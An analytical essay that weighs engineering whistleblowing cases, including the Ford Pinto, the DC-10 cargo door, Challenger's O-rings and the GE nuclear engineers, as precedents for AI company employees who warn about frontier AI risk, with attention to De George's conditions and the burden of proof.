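# Where engineering whistleblowing fails as a precedent for AI risk warnings, and what survives of it

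## The comparison and the terms it uses

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing, outside the normal chain of command, to someone who can act on it. Several of the best-known cases of the late twentieth century involved engineers. They often learned that a product was unsafe before customers or officials did, and they worked for companies with a large stake in its success. Teachers of engineering ethics still use these cases: the Ford Pinto's fuel system, an airliner's faulty cargo door, and the space shuttle Challenger's booster seals.

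In the 2020s some employees of frontier AI companies began to voice similar fears about their employers' products. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. In 2024 a group of these employees signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblower protection. Staff know things outsiders do not because they test and use models before release, and because the code and the results belong to the company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Sonia Katyal, proposes to narrow this gap between the industry and the public partly through whistleblowing.

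People who know both engineering and AI readily compare them. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, draws lessons from the Challenger disaster about schedule pressure and half-understood systems. That essay is about how a company should manage risk. A narrower comparison is between the engineers who warned of danger and AI employees who fear their companies' systems. It implies that if the engineers were right to speak and deserved protection, the AI employees are also right to speak and deserve the same protection.

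### Who has to hear it, and what it has to be about

Most scholars start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which combines earlier ones. It defines a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. The whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief engineer who uses their own authority to halt production is not a whistleblower.

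Earlier scholars disagreed about who had to receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some counted only complaints that reached an outsider, while others also counted internal complaints if the employee went to someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli took the broader view, arguing that an employee who goes around the chain of command challenges the organisation's authority whether the complaint goes to an ombudsman or a reporter. They admitted that nobody had data showing that a complaint within the chain was entirely different. A manager who receives one still learns that somebody knows about the practice and wants it to stop.

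P. B. Jubb later proposed a stricter definition, which *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adopts. Jubb's definition covers only disclosures that get onto the public record and are made to an external body with the potential to put things right. But the wrongdoing may be "actual, suspected or anticipated", so an employee who expects harm that has not yet happened can qualify. A textbook definition in *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press) adds the requirement that the discloser's belief in serious wrongdoing be justified.

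All of these definitions refer to wrongdoing, a word that fits the engineering cases a little awkwardly. A weak part is not in itself illegal. Near and Miceli open with an employee who tells the press that top management refuses to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant, and that refusal can count as the illegitimate practice. If managers have heard the concern, weighed it and honestly disagreed, it is much less clear that anyone has done wrong, though the danger may be just as great. The definition used here therefore includes danger alongside wrongdoing. Still, not every disagreement is whistleblowing. Near and Miceli treat merely suggesting a better way to do something the organisation is entitled to do as another form of dissent.

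### Three acts under one name

Suppose an engineer believes a fuel tank will rupture in a slow collision. The engineer can tell a vice president, write to the government's road safety agency, or phone a newspaper. People call all three whistleblowing, but *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) separates them because they raise different moral questions.

An internal warning is a concern that an employee raises only with colleagues, managers or the board. The company's secrets stay inside the company, and the company decides what to do. Near and Miceli count an internal warning as whistleblowing once the employee goes around the chain of command, but Jubb never counts it as whistleblowing.

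Once someone reports a problem to a regulator, the company no longer has full control over the decision. The agency may be able to demand documents or order a recall, and it can usually keep what it learns confidential while it investigates.

An employee who discloses information publicly gives up all control of it. Customers, legislators, competitors and people who might misuse it can all read it, and nobody can take it back if it proves mistaken. Boot finds that public disclosure raises the most ethical questions and tends to provoke hasty judgments of the discloser as either a traitor or a hero.

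One person may perform all three in turn. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, while at least 83 percent made their last report to an outside party. The true share who end up reporting outside is probably lower, because Beri and Baker sampled at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and people who report outside are more likely to become well known. However, they point out that a study without this bias also found that whistleblowers tended to move from internal to external reporting.

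At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample were insiders, perhaps because for many kinds of wrongdoing nobody else is in a position to know. At least 90 percent also knew the general scope and nature of what they reported, which in four cases out of five was still going on. The typical whistleblower in the sample had therefore seen something happening, rather than inferred that it might happen later.

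The choice among the three acts also has legal consequences. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, existing protections tend to apply when the whistleblower speaks on an appropriate topic and follows the established reporting procedure. An employee with a valid concern can therefore lose protection by reporting it to the wrong person or organization.

### The Pinto and De George's conditions

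Ford released the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in September 1970. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* says that the engineers responsible for its components gave their approval to their immediate supervisors, while crash-test results went up to a product meeting chaired by two vice presidents. Harold Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing programme, later testified that the highest level of management chose to produce the car knowing that it could catch fire in a low-speed rear-end collision and that fixes were feasible at nominal cost. Within a few months of the release, another test sent a standard Pinto backwards into a concrete wall at 21 miles per hour, and an engineer recorded the result in a report marked confidential.

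The same case study records that Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978 to modify the fuel system, after defending it in public for months. That year, three teenage girls died in Indiana when another vehicle struck their Pinto from behind and it burst into flames. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first such charge against a carmaker. The jury acquitted the company on all three counts in 1980, but *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002) treats the trial as a landmark. Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial* counts the girls as the 57th, 58th and 59th people to die in accidents involving the model.

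Richard De George, a philosopher of business ethics, discussed the case in a 1981 paper on the responsibilities of engineers in large organisations. He was wary of what he saw as a growing myth of the engineer as moral hero, and he held that an engineer's role does not usually include setting company policy or deciding how much risk is acceptable. The conditions he proposed reflect that caution. Lee reproduces them in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, and they are paraphrased below.

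1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has made the concern known to superiors.
3. Having got no satisfaction from them, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right about the situation and the company's policy is wrong.
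5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

An engineer who meets the first three conditions may go public, and one who meets all five must. De George offered the permission as a "rule of thumb". It requires no documents, so an engineer with a serious worry, poor proof and a board that will not listen is free to speak or stay silent. The first condition refers to harm that "will be done", as if the engineer already knew. But somebody has to judge whether the condition holds before the harm occurs, and the rule gives no standard for that judgement. This hardly matters when a fuel tank leaks in every test, but much depends on the choice of standard when a risk is speculative, meaning that people infer it from argument or indirect evidence without any past case of the harm to count.

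The conditions are also limited to going public. Internal warnings appear only as steps to complete first, and regulators do not appear at all. A confidential report to an agency exposes the company to less than a newspaper story does, so it would be strange to demand more of the person who makes one. The conditions are best read as an upper limit on what someone reporting to an agency has to show.

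Engineering students now meet a softer version. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a unit in an online ethics course, attributes to De George a list in which the whistleblower need not exhaust internal channels if doing so would be unreasonable given the risk to herself or others. Her evidence must still convince an impartial observer that her view of the threat is correct, but it no longer has to show that company policy is wrong. Instead of strong evidence that disclosure will work, she needs good reason to believe that it will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. These changes make a large difference to anyone whose case rests on probabilities, because hardly anyone can have strong evidence, in advance, of how a company or government will respond to a news story, but people can sometimes have good reason to expect a response.

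The Pinto case shows how the conditions work and how they can leave a case open. Burning cars are a serious harm. Superiors had the crash results, but passing a test report up the hierarchy is not the same as objecting, and the engineers had signed their approval. A crash test could show an impartial observer that the fuel system was weak, but showing that the policy was wrong took a further argument about cost and acceptable risk, the kind of decision De George thought engineers do not usually make. The acquittal settles little on that point, because the prosecution had to prove that Ford consciously disregarded the danger and departed substantially from acceptable standards, which is much harder than persuading a reasonable observer. As for prevention, Ford eventually recalled the car after a long public argument, but an engineer in 1971 could have hoped for a recall without knowing it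 would happen.

### When a difference matters

Someone who argues from precedent starts with a judgement about an old case, for instance that an engineer was right to disclose a defect. They identify the reason for that judgement and claim that the same reason holds in a new case, so the same judgement follows. A similarity or difference between the cases matters only if it bears on that reason. The judgement doesn't change if the next engineer designs boats instead of cars, because the type of product wasn't part of the reason. It may well change if the next engineer has only a hunch where the earlier one had crash tests, since the tests were part of why the disclosure was right.

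A difference between the engineering and AI cases matters only if it removes the reason the engineer's act was justified, required or protected. Each of these can have its own reason, so a difference may remove one and leave the others in place. For example, under De George's conditions, an engineer whose evidence would persuade only a few specialists is still permitted to go public but no longer required to. An engineer who meets every condition but talks to a reporter, where the statute covers only reports to an agency, is still morally justified but has lost legal protection.

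Applying the test takes judgment. When a reason comes in degrees, as evidence does, a difference weakens the precedent without destroying it. Some differences help the person who wants to speak. For example, if a company has no working internal channels, that person has fewer to exhaust first. The test also requires some agreement about what the reason was. If one person thinks engineers owe the public a warning because of their profession, and another thinks it is because of what they know, they will disagree about which later cases are alike, and listing more similarities will not settle the disagreement.

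Those who doubt that the engineering cases can guide AI employees have five differences to point to.

1. AI developers hold no licence. Licensure is legal permission to practise a profession, which a board can grant and withdraw, and nobody needs it to build an AI model.
2. AI risk had no physical failure mode to point to. A failure mode is a specific way in which a named part or process fails, with a cause that someone can test, as a fuel tank ruptures under a known impact.
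3. The feared harms are unprecedented, so they have no base rate, the frequency of such events in comparable past cases. Many are also diffuse, spread over so many people and causes that no single act or victim stands out.
4. Experts dispute the risks. Well-informed researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and some doubt that they are possible at all.
5. The evidence can itself be dangerous to publish. Proof that a model can help someone build a weapon may help a reader build one, which makes it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

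## 1972 to 1996: The aircraft and shuttle cases, and what their engineers could prove

Of the five differences, the missing failure mode is clearest in contrast with the aircraft and shuttle cases, where engineers could point to the part that worried them. On the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 it was a cargo door latch, and on the shuttle Challenger it was a rubber ring. Both parts later failed much as the engineers had feared, and people died. For the DC-10, it is roughly right to say that the evidence was plain and managers ignored it. The evidence about Challenger was less clear on the night before the launch, and much of what makes it look clear today comes from work that other people did after the accident.

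### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10 was a wide-bodied airliner whose cargo doors opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside pushed against the latches. On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973). Air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above it gave way. The crew managed to land. The NTSB blamed latches that had not engaged properly and a design that let the door look closed anyway.

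The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have issued an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. According to *DC-10 Case*, the head of the agency instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas that the company would develop a fix and send it to DC-10 owners in service bulletins. This spared the company publicity that would have helped its rival Lockheed. McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), dated 3 July, told airlines to modify and adjust the door mechanism.

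Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the fuselage and its doors, thought the fixes were inadequate. On 27 June 1972 he wrote a memo to his superior. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes his forecast that DC-10 cargo doors "will come open" over the next twenty years, which he expected would usually destroy the aircraft. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* identifies his superior as J. B. Hurt, who ran Convair's DC-10 support programme, and adds that Applegate suspected McDonnell Douglas of setting Convair up to take the blame.

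Applegate wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a more secure design. His managers felt that a contract clause covering disagreements over the design prevented this, and they did not pass his warning on. The manufacturer, the FAA and the NTSB all knew that a door had come off, and the NTSB sent its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) to the head of the FAA on 6 July. Applegate could add his judgement, as someone who knew the structure, that the proposed repairs would not hold.

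On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door after leaving Paris. Aviation Week's *French Cite Cargo Door in Dc-10 Crash* (1976) reports that six people fell from the aircraft at about 11,800 feet, almost the same height as the Windsor failure, and that none of the 346 aboard survived. Three days after the crash, the FAA telegraphed a directive requiring immediate modification of all DC-10 cargo doors under three service bulletins, dated 30 May, 19 June and 3 July 1972 (NTSB, 1974). These fixes had therefore been published at least twenty months before the FAA required them, and the oldest predated the Windsor accident. The FAA's later *AD 74-08-04* (1975) prohibited further flight until the doors had inspection ports and had passed a functional check.

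### Challenger: the warnings before January 1986

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets for NASA out of steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, sealed each joint. At ignition the pressure bent the metal and opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring outwards to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If they were slow, hot gas blew past them ("blow-by") and ate into the rubber ("erosion").

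The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the objections to 1977, when a pressure test showed the joint opening where the designers had expected it to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." He drafted two memos for his branch chief, in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

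In January 1985 a shuttle flew after record cold in Florida, with its O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two of the main joints and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the boosters, described the grease as black like coal. Thiokol then ran a bench test. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of a real joint and timed how long the ring took to touch the metal again. The ring never lost contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

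In June a nozzle joint from another flight turned out to have a primary ring that had never sealed. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He thought that if the same thing happened in a field joint, one of the joints between the main segments, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and that a failure would cause loss of life. He asked for a full-time team. The copy at the Online Ethics Center shows that a manager, J. R. Kapp, also put his name to the memo.

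The warning reached NASA headquarters on 19 August, when Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed officials on every known case of O-ring erosion. They described the lack of a good back-up seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Their written conclusions did not mention cold. Lund announced a task force the next day. But in October its members were complaining that the rest of the company was blocking them, and Robert Ebeling, who managed a neighbouring part of the rocket programme, opened a report with the word "HELP!"

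### The night of 27 January 1986

At about 2.30 in the afternoon, Florida time, Ebeling learned how cold it would be at the next morning's launch and gathered the engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah. He phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior man at the launch site, who asked NASA for a conference call. The main call began at 8.45 p.m. Lund presented the engineers' recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

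The NASA people on the line objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might make them wait until April. At about 10.30 Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

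According to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy and Reinartz told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, at five the next morning that some people at Thiokol had worried about the weather and that the matter was settled. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody in it. The launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and the two senior shuttle managers all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

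Neither Applegate nor the Thiokol engineers went to the press, a legislator or anyone else outside their projects before the disasters. Boisjoly did not think he should have. He told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and the following year he said he had been talking to people who had the power to stop the launch. There was hardly time to go to anyone else on the night before the launch, but his July memo came nearly six months before it, and Applegate's came twenty months before the Paris crash.

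The Thiokol engineers did become whistleblowers afterwards. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), written by one of the reporters who broke the story, recounts how McDonald stood up uninvited at a closed hearing on 10 February 1986, after a NASA official had testified that everyone agreed the temperatures were no problem. Nine days later, Boisjoly and Ebeling gave National Public Radio an anonymous account of the call, although Thiokol had ordered them not to talk. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then backed down when members of Congress threatened its contracts. These disclosures exposed how a known disaster had come about, which is different from warning strangers about one that may never happen. Both cases are weak precedents for going public beforehand but much better ones for listening to an internal warning.

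### What a failure mode gave the engineers

| | DC-10 | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named part | Latches of the rear cargo door | O-rings in the booster's field joints |
| Mechanism | Door looks closed with latches unengaged; pressure blows it open; cabin floor collapses | Joint opens at ignition; stiff ring seals too slowly; gas burns through |
| Something to measure or check | Whether the latches have engaged | Ring temperature, depth of erosion, time to regain contact |
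| Earlier damage | Windsor, June 1972 | Seven earlier flights with heat damage in a field joint |

NASA documented the Challenger failure mode in December 1982. It listed leakage at the case joints as a critical item, gave the cause, and described the effect as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

A warning of this kind can be checked by people who neither know nor trust the person making it. Someone who doubted Boisjoly could cool an O-ring and time its recovery, and someone who doubted Applegate could inspect a latch. Such a warning also narrows the remedy, since fixing a door or a joint didn't require giving up aircraft or rockets. But it doesn't give the probability of disaster. *Reflections on safety* recalls that shuttle managers put the chance of losing a crew at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at 1 in 100, a thousandfold disagreement about a machine with many documented failure modes.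 The programme lost two crews in 135 missions.

### The O-ring calculation

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to examine whether the engineers could have worked out the probability.

The shuttle had flown 24 times, but one pair of boosters sank, which leaves 23 flights with six field joints each, or 138 primary O-rings. Seven flights came back with heat damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On their own, these seven flights show little relationship between temperature and damage. The coldest had the most damaged rings, with three, but the warmest came second, with two. A class exercise from Montana State University fits a straight line to the seven points, and the line is nearly flat. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints the statisticians' introduction,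 wonders whether people would have read even this partial plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one fewer damaged ring.

All 16 flights without damage launched at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission reported damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above (a count that includes the flight whose boosters sank). If temperature made no difference, the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

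Leak tests might also have explained the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air, and in early 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had field-joint damage, compared with six of the next fifteen, and all four cold flights came after the change. But among those fifteen flights, the Commission's table shows damage on all four cold ones and only two of the eleven warm ones. The higher pressure may well have made the damage worse, but it doesn't account for the effect of cold.

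To get a probability for each temperature, the statisticians used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the chance that a given ring suffers heat damage and *T* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *bT*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and a negative *b* means that warmth lowers them. Simonoff (1999), working the example for students with nine damaged rings out of 138, gets *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156. Each extra degree of warmth then cuts the odds of damage by about 11 percent. Textbooks disagree slightly about which rings to count as damaged, and the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* sets that fit beside another, with *a* = 11.663 and *b* = −0.2162. The two curves give these chances of damage for a single ring:

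| Joint temperature | First fit | Second fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75°F | 3% | 1% |
| 60°F | 14% | 21% |
| 53°F (coldest earlier launch) | 26% | 55% |
| 31°F (Challenger) | 82% | 99% |

Damage to the first ring can lead to disaster only if the gas also gets past the back-up ring. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced that lower estimate to 2 percent.

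The Challenger estimate is weakest in its extrapolation to 31°F, which is 22 degrees below the 53°F to 81°F range of the earlier flights. Within the 95 percent confidence limits of Simonoff's slope, cooling a ring from 53°F to 31°F could multiply the odds of damage by less than two or by nearly a hundred. The form of the curve is also an assumption, since there was no earlier flight at 31°F to test it. The bench test makes the extrapolation believable because it gave a physical reason for the trend to continue in the cold. Together, the flight data and the bench test are strong evidence that the risk was going up, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

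### What they could show that night

The people on the call had none of this in front of them. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the launch was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone then pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was far blacker and spread further round the joint, and he passed the photographs around in Utah. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

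Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, largely blames the engineers for this. His book *Visual Explanations* finds that none of the thirteen charts they sent to NASA set O-ring damage against temperature. They gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights and left out the flights without damage, which are needed to see the pattern. With one proper scatterplot, he argues, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

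Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) answer that the engineers could not have drawn the plot. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures, in a long list of data that might explain the damage, and had received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because on the cold flight of January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F. They also think Tufte plotted the wrong thing, because his index adds up erosion, heating and blow-by, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring might not seal at all.

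Boisjoly is hardly neutral, but the reply is convincing about what data the engineers had, and it is supported by Tufte's own count of only two temperatures in the thirteen charts. That count also casts doubt on a story often told in statistics courses, that the engineers plotted the seven flights with damage and carelessly dropped the rest. Dalal and his co-authors do write that the seven-flight plot played an important part in the discussion, but their account is hard to reconcile with the count.

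In their reply, however, Robison and colleagues concede that an inference from two flights is "not in and of itself a very strong argument". They add that the seals had held when four full-size motors were fired on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50°F, under greater stresses than in flight. In their view, the engineers were applying a rule of caution rather than claiming to have proved a trend. The rule was that if you don't know why a part is malfunctioning, you shouldn't use it outside the conditions it has survived. The engineers would have preferred to stop flying until they had fixed the joint. NASA had rejected that in August, so they fell back on a limit of 53°F, which made their position look more arbitrary than it was.

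### How the damage came to seem normal

The evidence also failed to alarm people because they had been seeing it for years. The designers had expected that no hot gas would touch the rings. When the second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with a ring eroded by 0.053 inches, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. After that, a flight counted as acceptable if its erosion stayed within this limit and margin. The nozzle ring of 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem, but he waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

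The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation finds a deviation from what it expected, studies it, finds a reason to tolerate it and flies again. The safe return becomes evidence for tolerating a slightly larger one next time. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's own rules when others thought they had broken them to keep to a schedule. A waiver, for instance, was a signed and approved procedure.

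Vaughan's account is less flattering to the engineers than the popular version, and the testimony supports it. Boisjoly told the Commission about the test result that had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. In December 1985 McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, while the task force was still looking for a fix. His colleague Brian Russell had drafted the request, and when the chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the night before it. By that night the engineers had stopped treating the damage as normal, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, their customer, on the conference call.

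### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary flight readiness review, the contractor certifies in writing that its hardware is ready, and NASA looks for reasons to doubt it. Several people at Thiokol thought the call had reversed these roles. Lund testified that they were trying to prove to NASA that the motor would not work, and "we were unable to do that". Forty years later, Russell still calls this an impossible burden. Mulloy denied applying pressure and said he always probed a contractor's reasoning, and Russell once described the call as very much like a normal readiness review. But nobody at NASA seems to have asked Thiokol for evidence that the seals would work at 31°F.

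The statisticians' estimate shows why it matters which side has the burden of proof. If the chance of catastrophe was 13 percent, as they estimated, the flight would probably have succeeded, and no engineer could have proved that it would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, made a similar point to Boisjoly. Only one of the six field joints failed, so a proof that the cold would defeat the seals would have been wrong about five of them. If launches go ahead unless somebody proves they will fail, a launch with a 13 percent or even a 40 percent risk of catastrophe goes ahead. Under the opposite rule, Thiokol and NASA would have had to show that the joint was safe at 31°F, and they had no data from flights or full-size firings anywhere near that cold.

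The lesson from Challenger that depends least on the shuttle's hardware is about the burden of proof. Whoever carries that burden loses when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new hazard. Who carries it should therefore be decided before the argument begins, when nobody yet has a launch date to protect.

### How much of the clarity is hindsight

A door had already come off a DC-10 and its floor had collapsed when Applegate predicted that it would happen again. With Challenger, the part, the mechanism and the earlier damage were all on record by the summer of 1985. The curve, the 13 percent figure and the comparison of four flights out of four came later, from people who knew to look at temperature. Before the accident, temperature was one of several suspected causes, along with the putty, the test pressure and the occasional hair or piece of lint in a joint.

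So AI staff who are asked for evidence like the Challenger engineers' need to describe a specific unwanted behaviour closely enough that somebody else can look for it, and identify conditions that people can vary to see whether it becomes more common. They also need to count all the trials, including the uneventful ones. They are better placed to do this than Boisjoly was, since they can run a model thousands of times and he had 24 flights. They don't need a settled probability, which the engineers never had, so the demand is smaller than it first appears.

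The mechanism is harder to establish for AI. Chemists understand why rubber stiffens in the cold, which made it reasonable to extend the curve below 53°F. *Reflections on safety* notes that developers don't understand general-purpose models well enough to predict their risks reliably. An employee who has measured bad behaviour in today's model and fears something worse from its successor is also extrapolating beyond the data, but has no bench test to show that the trend will continue. That weakens any claim that disaster is coming. It does much less to weaken the claim Thiokol's engineers actually made, which was that the company was about to go beyond anything it had tested and couldn't say what would happen.

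## 1976 to 1987: Warnings about reactors and missile defence before any failure

Boisjoly had photographs of soot, and Applegate could point to a door that had already come off in flight. But other engineers in these years publicly warned of disasters that had not happened, and equally qualified people told them they were wrong. Their position is closer to that of AI employees, whose warnings other experts also dispute.

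### Three engineers leave General Electric

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and called reporters. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, they were middle managers who had spent most of their working lives on nuclear power plants. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had designed safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containment devices. They planned to work full time for a measure on California's June ballot that would curb the building of new reactors.

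Their claims were sweeping. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". He wrote that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste storage were unsafe, that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and that the world would run short of uranium and turn to plutonium. A fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shaken him. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set light to the insulation, and the flames had spread to the cables of safety systems. "I thought we had built in overkill," he told reporters. All three were also upset by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and by India's test of a bomb.

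The three engineers did not separate the question of whether a cable fire can disable control systems from the question of whether Egypt would build a bomb. A designer of control systems has unusual authority on the first question, but little more than any newspaper reader on the second.

General Electric (GE) replied that the three engineers had never raised "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power" with management. The engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts. Time added that they offered no new arguments, and that some scientists suspected the timing was political. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. This background matters to a listener who can't judge the engineering and has to decide how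 much weight to give three experts changing their minds, though it has no bearing on whether a safety system would work. The dispute over what they told their superiors also leaves it unclear whether they met De George's second condition, let alone the third, which would have required them to go to the board.

Robert Pollard, who worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had resigned with similar complaints. Officials responded quickly. On 17 February the NRC's chairman wrote about the four men's concerns to the agency's standing committee of reactor experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and a working group of the committee later went through them at a public meeting. Congress began hearings on 18 February. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader pointed out in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that the senator who invited the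 four to testify had been the leading booster of atomic power for two decades. The record of the hearings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages.

A month after resigning, the critics had put their case to Congress and technical reviewers had it in hand, without anyone having to agree with them first. When Congress asked how many safety issues could stay unresolved before plants should have to cut back, the committee's chairman, Moeller, answered in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that the type of issue mattered more than the number. The least serious type was one that further study would probably show to be harmless. His answer was reasonable, but somebody still had to decide which issues were of that type, and this was much of what the critics and the industry disagreed about.

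### What Three Mile Island confirmed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Because the instrument readings were misleading, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

The accident showed, as Minor had written, that the safety systems of an American reactor could not be relied on to prevent a major accident. It also exposed weaknesses in control-room design, a subject Hubbard and Minor knew well. President Carter's investigators found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. The agency could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it, and it had left some of these problems open for years.

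The accident gave much less support to the engineers' other claims. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor, which was a different type from GE's, so the accident didn't test the designs the three knew best. It had no bearing on sabotage or the spread of weapons. A meltdown inside an intact containment is poor evidence of a danger to all life on the planet. Supporters of nuclear power could fairly say that the last safeguard had worked, and opponents could reply that the earlier ones had failed. A single accident is also thin evidence about how soon to expect another.

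A narrower worry concerned the Mark I, the containment around many of GE's reactors. It could be small because escaping steam would pass into a ring-shaped tank of water, the torus, and condense there. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, has published government memos from September 1972 in which a safety official named Hanauer recommended that regulators stop licensing containments that worked this way. According to NIRS, his superior, Joseph Hendrie, agreed with much of this but refused because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power". Hendrie later became chairman of the NRC. After the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in 1978 about exemptions for Mark I plants, he replied that staff would in future tell the commissioners about every exemption from the reactor rules. In 1980 the agency issued guidance on reinforcing the torus. GE's account in Nuclear Engineering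 International lists the changes: devices to spread the steam bubbles, deflectors to break up the pressure, and stronger supports.

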